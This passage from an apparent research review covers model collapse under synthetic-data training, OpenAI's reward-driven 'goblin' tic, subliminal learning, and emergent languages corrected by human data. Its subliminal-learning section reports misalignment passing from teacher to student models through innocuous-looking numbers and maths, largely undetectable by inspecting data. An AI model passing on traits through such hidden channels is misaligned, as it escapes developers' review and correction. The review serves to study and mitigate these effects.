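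Competing ways of saying the same thing behave similarly. Suppose 1% of writers use a regional spelling. Resampling leaves its expected share at 1%, but every chain eventually uses that spelling either always or never, and the chance that it dies out is 99%. If two words are equally common, each is equally likely to survive. Copying can therefore settle a convention without a partner or a reward, but it is slow when the choice comes up often. If the choice between the two words comes up 1,000 times in each corpus, one takes about 1,400 generations on average to disappear.

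Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of available text and find that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is less reassuring for a dialect word with a dozen written examples than for language as a whole. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups.

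These calculations also assume that a model writes words as often as it has read them. But developers often lower a setting called the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words more strongly. At a temperature of 0.7, a choice that people split 60 to 40 becomes 64 to 36 in the model's output. If each new model learns from the previous one's output, the split is about 92 to 8 after five generations, however large the corpus.

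### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated copying on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They repeated the process up to a ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

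Perplexity on human text rose by 20 to 28 points when the later models trained on no original text, but the damage was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of it. Training length also differed between the two versions of the experiment, so the original text may not explain all of the improvement.

Later models generated more text that was highly probable under the first model, which is the expected narrowing. But they also produced some sequences that the first model would never have generated. For example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about the masons who built medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits whose tails were black, white, blue, red and yellow.

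Part of this may be due to how the models produced text. The researchers used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one, and so narrows the text at every generation, much as a low temperature does. They checked whether repetition was to blame by penalising it, but the penalty doubled the perplexity.

The decline also had a limit. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that in the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose, fell back a little and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. A model at that level is clearly worse but not useless.

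### Keeping the original data

In the Wikipedia experiment without original text, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because new machine text is added to the existing web rather than replacing it.

Researchers pretrained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, starting with a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model started from scratch and trained either on the previous model's stories alone (replacement) or on those stories plus all the earlier training data (accumulation). Under replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose with each generation, and by the eighth a model was writing non-words like "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell.

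Accumulation gives later models more data, so the researchers also tried replacing the old data with ever larger sets of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A linear regression shows why the original data makes such a difference. Each data point has d inputs x and an output

y = x · w* + noise,

where w* is the true relationship and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T data points. It then labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. Earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that when new data replaces old, the error after n generations is

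σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that when the data accumulates, the error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × ( 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² ),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. At generation i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the estimate by 1/i as much as it would alone. Squaring that gives 1/i², and those terms add up to a finite number.

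The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| In the limit | no bound | no bound | 1.64 |

By generation 100, the original data makes up only 1% of the accumulated set, but it still limits the error. Keeping every earlier sample also helps in the bell-curve example, where the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

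Two details limit what the experiments show about human conventions. The language models stayed close to their original dataset of children's stories, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories. The researchers also tested image models on photographs of faces. Even with accumulation, these models' error rose slowly, and their pictures still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A model's average error can stay low while it loses features that appear in only a minority of the data.

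### Where the dispute stands

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, also a lead author of the accumulation paper, reviewed 28 papers with colleagues and found eight definitions. In one case, two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group counted any increase as collapse, and the other counted only an increase without limit. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also states that the field has no general definition.

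Researchers disagree about whether a little synthetic text is harmful. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also says a small share can be enough to cause collapse. These findings are compatible with the accumulation result, because a model's error can stay bounded even if more data doesn't improve the model.

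More recently, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examined which machine text causes collapse by treating models as a network and tracing which models learn from which. A model collapses if its data comes, directly or through other models, from an unstable source, but not if it trains only on synthetic data from a stable one. This makes one round of distillation from a fixed teacher much safer than a long chain of models, at least for this kind of error.

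*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that sufficient human data prevents collapse but that small fixed proportions may not, and describes the required amount as an open question. Loss of diversity is the main concern in most of these accounts. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose rare material, though they do not expect error to grow catastrophically. They found no work connecting that loss to whether data accumulates. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites evidence from Guo and colleagues that training on synthetic text reduces variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning from one generation to the next.

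### How much synthetic text goes into pretraining

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much of a leading model's pretraining data is synthetic, but the amounts are certainly large. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes an Nvidia tool for generating training data, cites a guide to producing trillions of tokens of synthetic text. For comparison, Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in total.

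Some synthetic text gets into training data by accident. In February 2024, Sam Altman said OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at roughly a thousandth of all the words people produce. That is more than 36 trillion words a year, though most of them presumably stay in private chats. Altman's figure is nearly three years old.

Developers can't easily tell how much of the text they collect was written by machines. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of model collapse give no method for checking whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the standard precaution is to keep human data in the training mix, and warns that models relying on a few synthetic sources are more fragile than those drawing on many.

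The kind of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. In one common technique, a model rephrases web pages written by people. The facts and topics still come from people, but the model chooses the words, and many linguistic conventions lie in word choice. A measure of factual accuracy could miss a change in those conventions.

### When every copy leans the same way

In the regression and bell curve examples, errors are random, so keeping old data lets them average out. But a reward or filter that favours some feature pushes every generation in the same direction.

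Suppose that in the bell-curve example such a preference shifts each synthetic batch by an amount b from the current mean. After one human batch and 99 synthetic ones, replacement has moved the mean by 99b. With accumulation, each shift counts for less, but the total is

b × ( 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ) ≈ 4.2b,

and this sum keeps growing, however slowly, because the terms 1/i have no finite total. The original human data therefore limits random drift but only slows down a consistent push.

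Adding new human data in every generation works better. If a share h of each generation's data is new human data and the rest comes from the latest model, the mean settles at a distance of b(1 − h)/h from the human mean. That distance is 9b with 10% human data and b with 50%. A constant share of human data can therefore limit the drift but not remove it, and a small share still allows a large drift.

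### A reward for nerdiness

ChatGPT's increasing use of the word "goblin" is a real example of such a push. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

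The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time, the investigators found it concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

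The prompt alone could have explained some whimsy, so OpenAI examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more frequent with the prompt, they also became more frequent without it, by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point.

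OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread a habit like this:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Some of these outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from the examples becomes even more inclined to use the word.

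Steps 4 and 5 make the habit hard to contain. An output written under the Nerdy prompt can become a training example with no sign of where it came from. If a model fine-tuned on such examples is then the reference for a KL penalty, the penalty would no longer discourage mentions of goblins.

A small reward, like a judge's mild preference, is enough to start the process. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.1, an advantage of about 0.1 could raise the probability of a rare word by 175%. OpenAI does not disclose how large the advantage was or whether it used such a penalty.

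When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Getting the goblins out

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after GPT-5.4 launched. Creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. The drop could have happened without any change in the model. If Nerdy accounted for two thirds of "goblin" mentions and its users moved to a setting with the ordinary rate, total mentions would immediately fall by about 66%.

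For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its mentions of goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* also quotes this wording. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the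 instruction.

The first of the three tests of a correction is whether the behaviour stops where the correction applies. The drop in goblins after Nerdy was retired passes this test in a limited sense, since the setting that produced most of them was gone. OpenAI gives no count of goblins with and without the Codex instruction.

An instruction in Codex does not affect GPT-5.5 in other products, and a filter on creature words does not remove any other habits that the reward for playfulness encouraged. In Hanabi, agents that could no longer use one convention soon expressed the same meaning in another way, and a model trained to be whimsical might likewise start overusing a different word. OpenAI looked for creatures other than the original two, but it reports no test for other kinds of tic.

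GPT-5.5 comes closest to testing whether the habit returns after further training. Retiring the personality did not keep goblins out of GPT-5.5, because the examples were already in its training data. However, GPT-5.5 was trained without the full repair. Testing that repair would require a model trained from the start on filtered data and without the reward. OpenAI's report has no results for such a model, and there appear to be no published goblin counts for any model after GPT-5.5, including GPT-6 Astra.

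Outsiders would have trouble doing the count themselves, because a rare word may show up clearly in millions of conversations but not at all in a short test. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes how LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, found the habit in its traffic. The post also reports that about an hour of simple one-question chats with various GPT models produced no mention of goblins.

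It is also unclear how much each step of the loop contributed. OpenAI did not report comparing models trained with and without the Nerdy reward, or testing the reward without the model's own outputs in the fine-tuning data. Mentions rose without the prompt during reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of the habit spread before any outputs were reused as examples. The rise in GPT-5.5 suggests that the reused examples also contributed, but the models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or another model made the judgements behind the Nerdy reward, so the habit could have started with human preferences, a model's preferences or an accident of how the company defined playfulness.

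The word filter is based on the assumption that the habit spreads only through examples that mention creatures. Research on subliminal learning gives a reason to doubt this, because it shows that a student model can learn a teacher model's trait from data that never refers to that trait.

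## Traits passed on through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described this effect. Some student models picked up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers, and others became harmful after training on ordinary-looking mathematics. Researchers have since disputed how robust the effect is and what causes it.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment had five steps:

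1. Take a language model and add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard every answer that isn't a plain list of numbers in a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. This is the student.
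5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The journal version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect when the teacher writes code or mathematical reasoning.

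More worrying traits, such as misalignment, also spread. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, had it solve mathematics problems, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also spread through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

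The trait usually reached only students built on the same model as the teacher. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The numbers thus resemble a private code shared by closely related models. Hanabi agents developed their private hints because the hints won points, but the teacher received no reward for encoding its preference for owls in the numbers.

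### Why a student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on any of a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started from the same parameters. The argument is short if training reduces the squared difference between their outputs. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) describe how the outputs for input x respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. A training step of size η changes the student's parameters by

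s = η · E[ J(x)ᵀ J(x) ] · Δ,

and the part of this change that lies along the teacher's own is proportional to

Δ · s = η · E[ ‖J(x)Δ‖² ] ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step s never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If Δ came from a training step that made the teacher like owls more, then s makes the student like owls more too, unless that training step left the teacher's outputs on these inputs unchanged.

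Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its liking for owls is a, and its score for some number is 0.5a + b. Raising the teacher's a by 1 raises its number score by 0.5. A student that takes a step of size 0.2 towards the new number score raises a by 0.05 and b by 0.1, so it likes owls slightly more even though it was trained only on the number score. If it trains until the number scores match, a rises by 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's change. If the student were a different model, with a number score of b − 0.5a, the same training would make it like owls less.

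The proof shows the direction of one small training step, but not the size of the effect after thousands of steps. It also doesn't directly cover the owl teacher, which had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its prompt.

### The case that LoRA causes it

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a popular shortcut in fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a small correction, called an adapter:

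W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A.

If W₀ is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, then B is 4,000 × r and A is r × 4,000. At rank r = 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets the correction's strength.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"). The table shows how often the student's answers contained "wolf" after this training, compared with 8.9% before it.

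| Rank of adapter | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect grew and then shrank as rank increased, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. The rank that produced the strongest effect varied by animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

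The system prompt mattered as much as the adapter's rank. Nief and colleagues restored most of the student's preference for cats and eagles by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. When they switched it on everywhere except that word, little of the preference remained. The student had apparently tied the preference to words that appeared in every training example. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on behaviour.

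It is unclear whether this objection applies to the original GPT-4.1 results, which were stronger and more consistent than those from open models. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's public interface, and OpenAI does not disclose the training method, so outsiders can't tell whether it was LoRA.

Later results weaken the claim about LoRA but not the one about prompts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model. In Qwen, the trait also transfers at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning, given enough data and a learning rate suited to the rank. Full fine-tuning can need hundreds of thousands of examples. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier to produce but is not necessary for it.

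### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers teachers with a prompt. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction. They computed one for each trait:

v = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt.

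Removing the vector v from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers eliminated nearly all of the trait transfer. The students had learned a similar vector, and reversing their change along it removed more than half of the trait behaviour.

The vector v also helps predict which traits will spread. Across 16 animals, the more v changed an untrained Qwen model's stated favourite, the more the student picked up the preference for that animal (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, v had no effect, and the student did not pick up the preference.

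Hadley and Gultepe (2026) partly disagree in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. In their experiments, students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to create the teacher's preference. If they had used a prompt instead, students acquired the preference without any such vector. The two research teams computed their vectors from different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

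Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers reflect meaningful associations, such as cats and nine lives. If so, random noise in the model's weights should weaken the transfer. But adding the same noise to teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections inside the model carry much of the signal.

Those connections are not entirely random. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher model that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, another trait, often a closely related one, increased more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss a larger change in a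 related trait.

### Why it takes so many examples

Experiments on subliminal learning typically use tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether smaller datasets contain too little information or too much noise. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and tested whether the student could recover it from number lists. When the student saw the teacher's full probabilities for each next number, it recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. When it saw only the numbers the teacher picked, it did much worse, even with tens of thousands of lists.

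Noise is therefore the main problem. A single pick says little about the probabilities behind it, and some parts of a trait barely affect those probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' approximation, a student that trains to convergence recovers each part of the vector with a typical error of

1 / √(λN),

where λ measures how strongly that part affects the numbers and N is how many sampled tokens the student sees. If one part affects them a hundredth as strongly as another by this measure, the student needs a hundred times as much data to learn it equally well.

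Developers often train small models on a larger model's full probabilities, which removes this protection. Tang and colleagues used this kind of training on ordinary text that never mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be. They trained thousands of students on number lists, along with controls whose teacher had no favourite animal. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control and, for those students only, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

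| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeded chance in every row, so it does not require a shared starting point. But transfer between different models was usually tiny, and the medians exclude the many students that did not beat the controls. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

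Training on full probabilities again made transfer easier, and a preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Using a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Keeping the trait out

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty for leaving the original model. Their loss is

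imitation loss + λ(t) · D( original model ‖ student ).

The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero, so the student stays close to the original model early on and can move further from it later. The table gives average changes from the original model, in percentage points, for five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The animal columns show the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal, averaged over training.

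| Training | Animal, from numbers | Animal, from reasoning | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Data from a biased teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased teacher, with early KL penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the transfer and reduced mathematics gains only slightly on average, but results varied. Llama 3 gained 7.3 points less in mathematics with the penalty than without it, and Gemma 3's animal preference still rose by 4.1 points when it trained on reasoning text. The penalty also preserved a language convention. Students that learned mathematics from French reasoning kept answering English questions in English and retained much of their improvement in mathematics.

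The alternatives were less reliable. Student models often acquired the trait even when Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in the training data. Freezing the model's early layers only partly reduced the transfer, and freezing more layers lowered accuracy further.

A penalty applied only in the final pass reduced accuracy and suppressed the trait less. This supports the earlier suspicion that an anchor is better at preventing drift than correcting it.

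Two other methods target a particular trait, so the developer must know which trait to look for. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how far a student had moved in the direction of the trait and penalised only movement outside a permitted range. In a Qwen model that learned from a malicious teacher's numbers, this cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports preliminary evidence for a simpler method. When the system prompt mentioned owls during training, the student did not develop a general preference for them.

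### Reading the data or judging the answers

People are unlikely to find such a trait by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and saw no sign of it, and the language models they asked to look for it could not reliably detect it. No single list looks suspicious, because the signal lies in small statistical differences across thousands of lists.

Suppose a model's love of owls raises one number's share of the lists from 1% to 1.2%. Even if a developer knew the normal share exactly, detecting the change at 5% significance and 80% power would take about 20,000 numbers. The developer also couldn't tell from the result that the trait involved owls, because the link between that number and owls exists only inside the model.

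Automatic filtering can also fail. One approach, data attribution, estimates how much each part of the training data influenced a model's behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that most methods correctly identified the most influential tokens, but student models trained only on the least influential ones sometimes learned as much of the trait as those trained on a random selection of tokens.

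The student's answers are easier to judge than its training data. A person who can't find owls in a list of numbers can still notice that a model keeps naming them and choose other answers, without knowing where the model's preference came from. Suppose a student names owls 60% of the time. Under RLHF with a KL penalty and β at 0.1, the optimal model would return to naming them 12% of the time once other answers earned about 0.24 more reward.

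Raters would, however, need to see the trait to correct it. The rank 32 wolf student named wolves 12.9% of the time with an empty prompt, not far above the original 8.9%, but 50.4% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. Feedback collected under one prompt could therefore miss most of the trait or correct it only under that prompt. Raters would also have to ask about related traits, such as green as well as emerald.

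No published study appears to have tested whether human feedback removes a trait learned this way. The closest evidence is about further training in general. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained a small Qwen model on numbers from either an owl-loving teacher or a neutral one, then continued training without those numbers. Depending on how training continued, the owl-loving teacher's numbers ended up lowering the model's preference for owls (an average effect of −0.658 on a log-likelihood scale), leaving it almost unchanged (+0.008) or raising it (+0.658).

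Xu designed these three continuations to have different effects. With ordinary data in random orders, the effect of the owl numbers was positive in 29 of 42 runs and negative in 13. Later training can therefore reverse a hidden trait or bring one out. The optimiser, the program that updates the model's parameters, stored part of the influence in its running average of recent updates. When Xu copied only this average into a model trained on neutral numbers, the model's answers did not change at first, but differences inside it grew as training continued. A test immediately after training on the owl numbers could miss this influence. However, the continuations lasted only about eight updates, and a developer who started the next stage with a fresh optimiser would discard the part stored in the average.

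Using a machine judge for the correction could introduce a new trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write made-up words or numbers, which a copy of the same base model then scored. This judge had a favourite animal, but the students received only its scores. In 17 of 46 experiments, the student's preferences shifted detectably towards that animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by several per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family.

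Human raters share no parameters with the student, so their judgements should not carry traits in this way. But in RLHF the student learns from a reward model, which developers often build from a related language model. No one has tested whether a reward model trained on human choices can still pass on a hidden trait of its own.

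## Human data that comes late

Developers often notice a private code or an odd habit only after a model has learned it. For example, GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward. Human data that arrives at that point has to change something the model already does. Researchers have studied this by giving models a language or a disposition and then training them on something different. The results range widely, from a disposition that disappeared after about 120 examples to one that largely survived training on two million conversations.

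### The same examples before or after self-play

Lowe and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave agents a fixed set of examples of a target language and varied when the agents saw them. Some agents first developed their own code through self-play until their score stopped improving, then learned to imitate the examples. Others imitated the examples before starting self-play. Still others saw some of the examples during self-play and the rest at the end.

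The researchers used two games. In the object game, a speaker sees an object with six properties, such as colour and shape, and describes it in six words from a vocabulary of 60. The listener has to work out the value of all six properties. Each property has ten possible values, so there are a million objects. A program supplied the target language by giving each value its own word. In the image game, a speaker describes a photograph in up to 15 words, and the listener has to find it among ten. The target language was English, taken from captions that people had written. In both games, they tested how well the trained listener understood an expert speaker of the target language.

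Showing agents all the examples before self-play worked best in both games. In the object game, agents trained this way needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy. In the image game, a budget of 10,000 captions gave the highest accuracy when agents saw all of them first. However, self-play helped in the object game only if agents had already seen at least 17 examples. With fewer, they did no better than agents trained only by imitation.

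Lowe and colleagues give three reasons why starting with self-play works badly. One is that inventing a language is hard. The listener may as well ignore the speaker's words while they mean nothing, and the speaker gains nothing by using words consistently while the listener ignores them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. A few examples at the start can get the agents past it.

Another reason is that the languages agents invent are usually very different from human ones, so knowing one is little help in learning the other. To test how much early human data changed this, the researchers trained populations of 50 agents on the image game and distilled each population into a single agent. That agent understood other members of its population whether the population had started with 1,000 captions or 10,000, but it understood the English speaker much better with 10,000.

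The last reason concerns fine-tuning itself. To simulate perfect self-play, Lowe and colleagues used a program to write languages for the object game with exactly the same structure as the target. These languages differed only in word order and in the word for each value. An agent distilled from 50 of them still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as one distilled from agents that had seen the examples before self-play. During fine-tuning, the first agent did not use the languages' shared structure to fill in the words missing from the examples.

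### What four corrected words do to the other six

In the ten-word game, private meanings left over from self-play clashed with the human words that the agents learned later. A short calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose the agents have settled on a perfect private code at random, and human examples then teach them four words. Each of the other six words keeps its private meaning, which has a 4/10 chance of being one of the four objects that now have a human word. On average,

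6 × 4/10 = 2.4

words become duplicates, and the same number of objects end up with no word at all. The agents could tell each other about all ten objects before the correction, but only about 7.6 of them afterwards. A private code avoids every clash only if its versions of the four words already stood for the same four objects in some order, which is true of one code in 210.

If the examples come first, six words remain for the six unnamed objects. Any perfect code that self-play finds for them is consistent with the human words, so the agents can still communicate about all ten objects.

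A person talking to these agents would notice less of a difference, since they would have 4.6 words in common on average after late correction and five after early correction. The main drawback of correcting late is that the agents' own code stops working.

More self-play could resolve the clashes, but it could also make the models lose the human use of words they had learned. In the image game, Lowe and colleagues found that imitation followed by one long stretch of self-play did much worse than alternating between the two. The human data had to come first and then return during training, much as self-play in Diplomacy and driving keeps a human anchor throughout. Keeping the speaker fixed for part of the training helped slightly more.

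In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) asked a different question, whether an agent that had only practised listening could also speak, but reached similar conclusions. Two agents that invented their own language could swap roles and still succeed more than 96% of the time when describing simple shapes. But a word's meaning often depended on which agent used it.

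The researchers then replaced one partner with a program that spoke a fixed target language, and let the learner practise with itself after each exchange. This time the learner learned the program's vocabulary and used it both to speak and to listen. On a harder set of everyday objects, where the program mentioned only the most useful features, one type of agent that had trained as a listener succeeded only about half the time as a speaker. In both games, the learner heard the target language from the beginning, so self-play extended that language instead of creating a different one that the learner would later have to replace.

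These agents were small networks with no training before the experiment. Lowe and colleagues note that they did not study agents pretrained on large collections of text. But size alone may not remove the problem. The Hanabi agents described earlier also needed at least thousands of games to adapt to partners with unfamiliar conventions.

### When a private language is a useful start

Some researchers have used invented languages to prepare a network for human ones. In *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation* (Li, Ponti and colleagues, 2020), networks first played picture-guessing games without any human language, then learned to translate from a small number of examples. The researchers were interested in the many languages with too little written text for ordinary pretraining.

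Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, measured the benefit in ten languages, including Hebrew, Urdu and Basque. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a speaker and a listener on a guessing game with 2.8 million photographs and no captions.
2. Have the speaker describe photographs in its private language, producing a corpus of 2 million tokens.
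3. Train a new language model on this corpus.
4. Train the same model on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text in a human language.

The private corpus lowered the model's perplexity on the human language by 24.6% on average compared with training on Wikipedia text alone. It even worked better than the same amount of Spanish text. Yao and colleagues suggest that short, repetitive descriptions of pictures are easier to learn from than Wikipedia articles.

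Further tests suggest that the model learned something quite general. With a larger private corpus, perplexity on Romanian fell from 265 to 198. When the researchers shuffled the words within each message, perplexity still fell to 211, so about 80% of the benefit did not depend on word order. In Hebrew, almost 90% of the benefit remained after shuffling. Pretraining on messages from an untrained speaker gave worse results than no pretraining.

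Increasing the private text from 2 million to 30 million tokens lowered perplexity by only another 2.4%, while the same increase in Spanish text lowered it by 23.8%.

The benefit also shrank as human data became more plentiful. Yao and colleagues trained a model to write English captions for photographs after pretraining it on private captions, on English captions from the web, or not at all. The table shows its scores on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the captions people wrote for the same photograph.

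| Human captions in the final training | No pretraining | Private captions first | English captions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30.8 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| 50,000 | 78.3 | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| Full dataset | 117.5 | 118.1 | 118.5 |

In this experiment, the researchers kept only the part of the pretrained network that processes the picture. Also keeping the part that writes the caption made the results worse. Practice with a private language evidently taught the network something useful about pictures, but what it learned about writing did not help with English.

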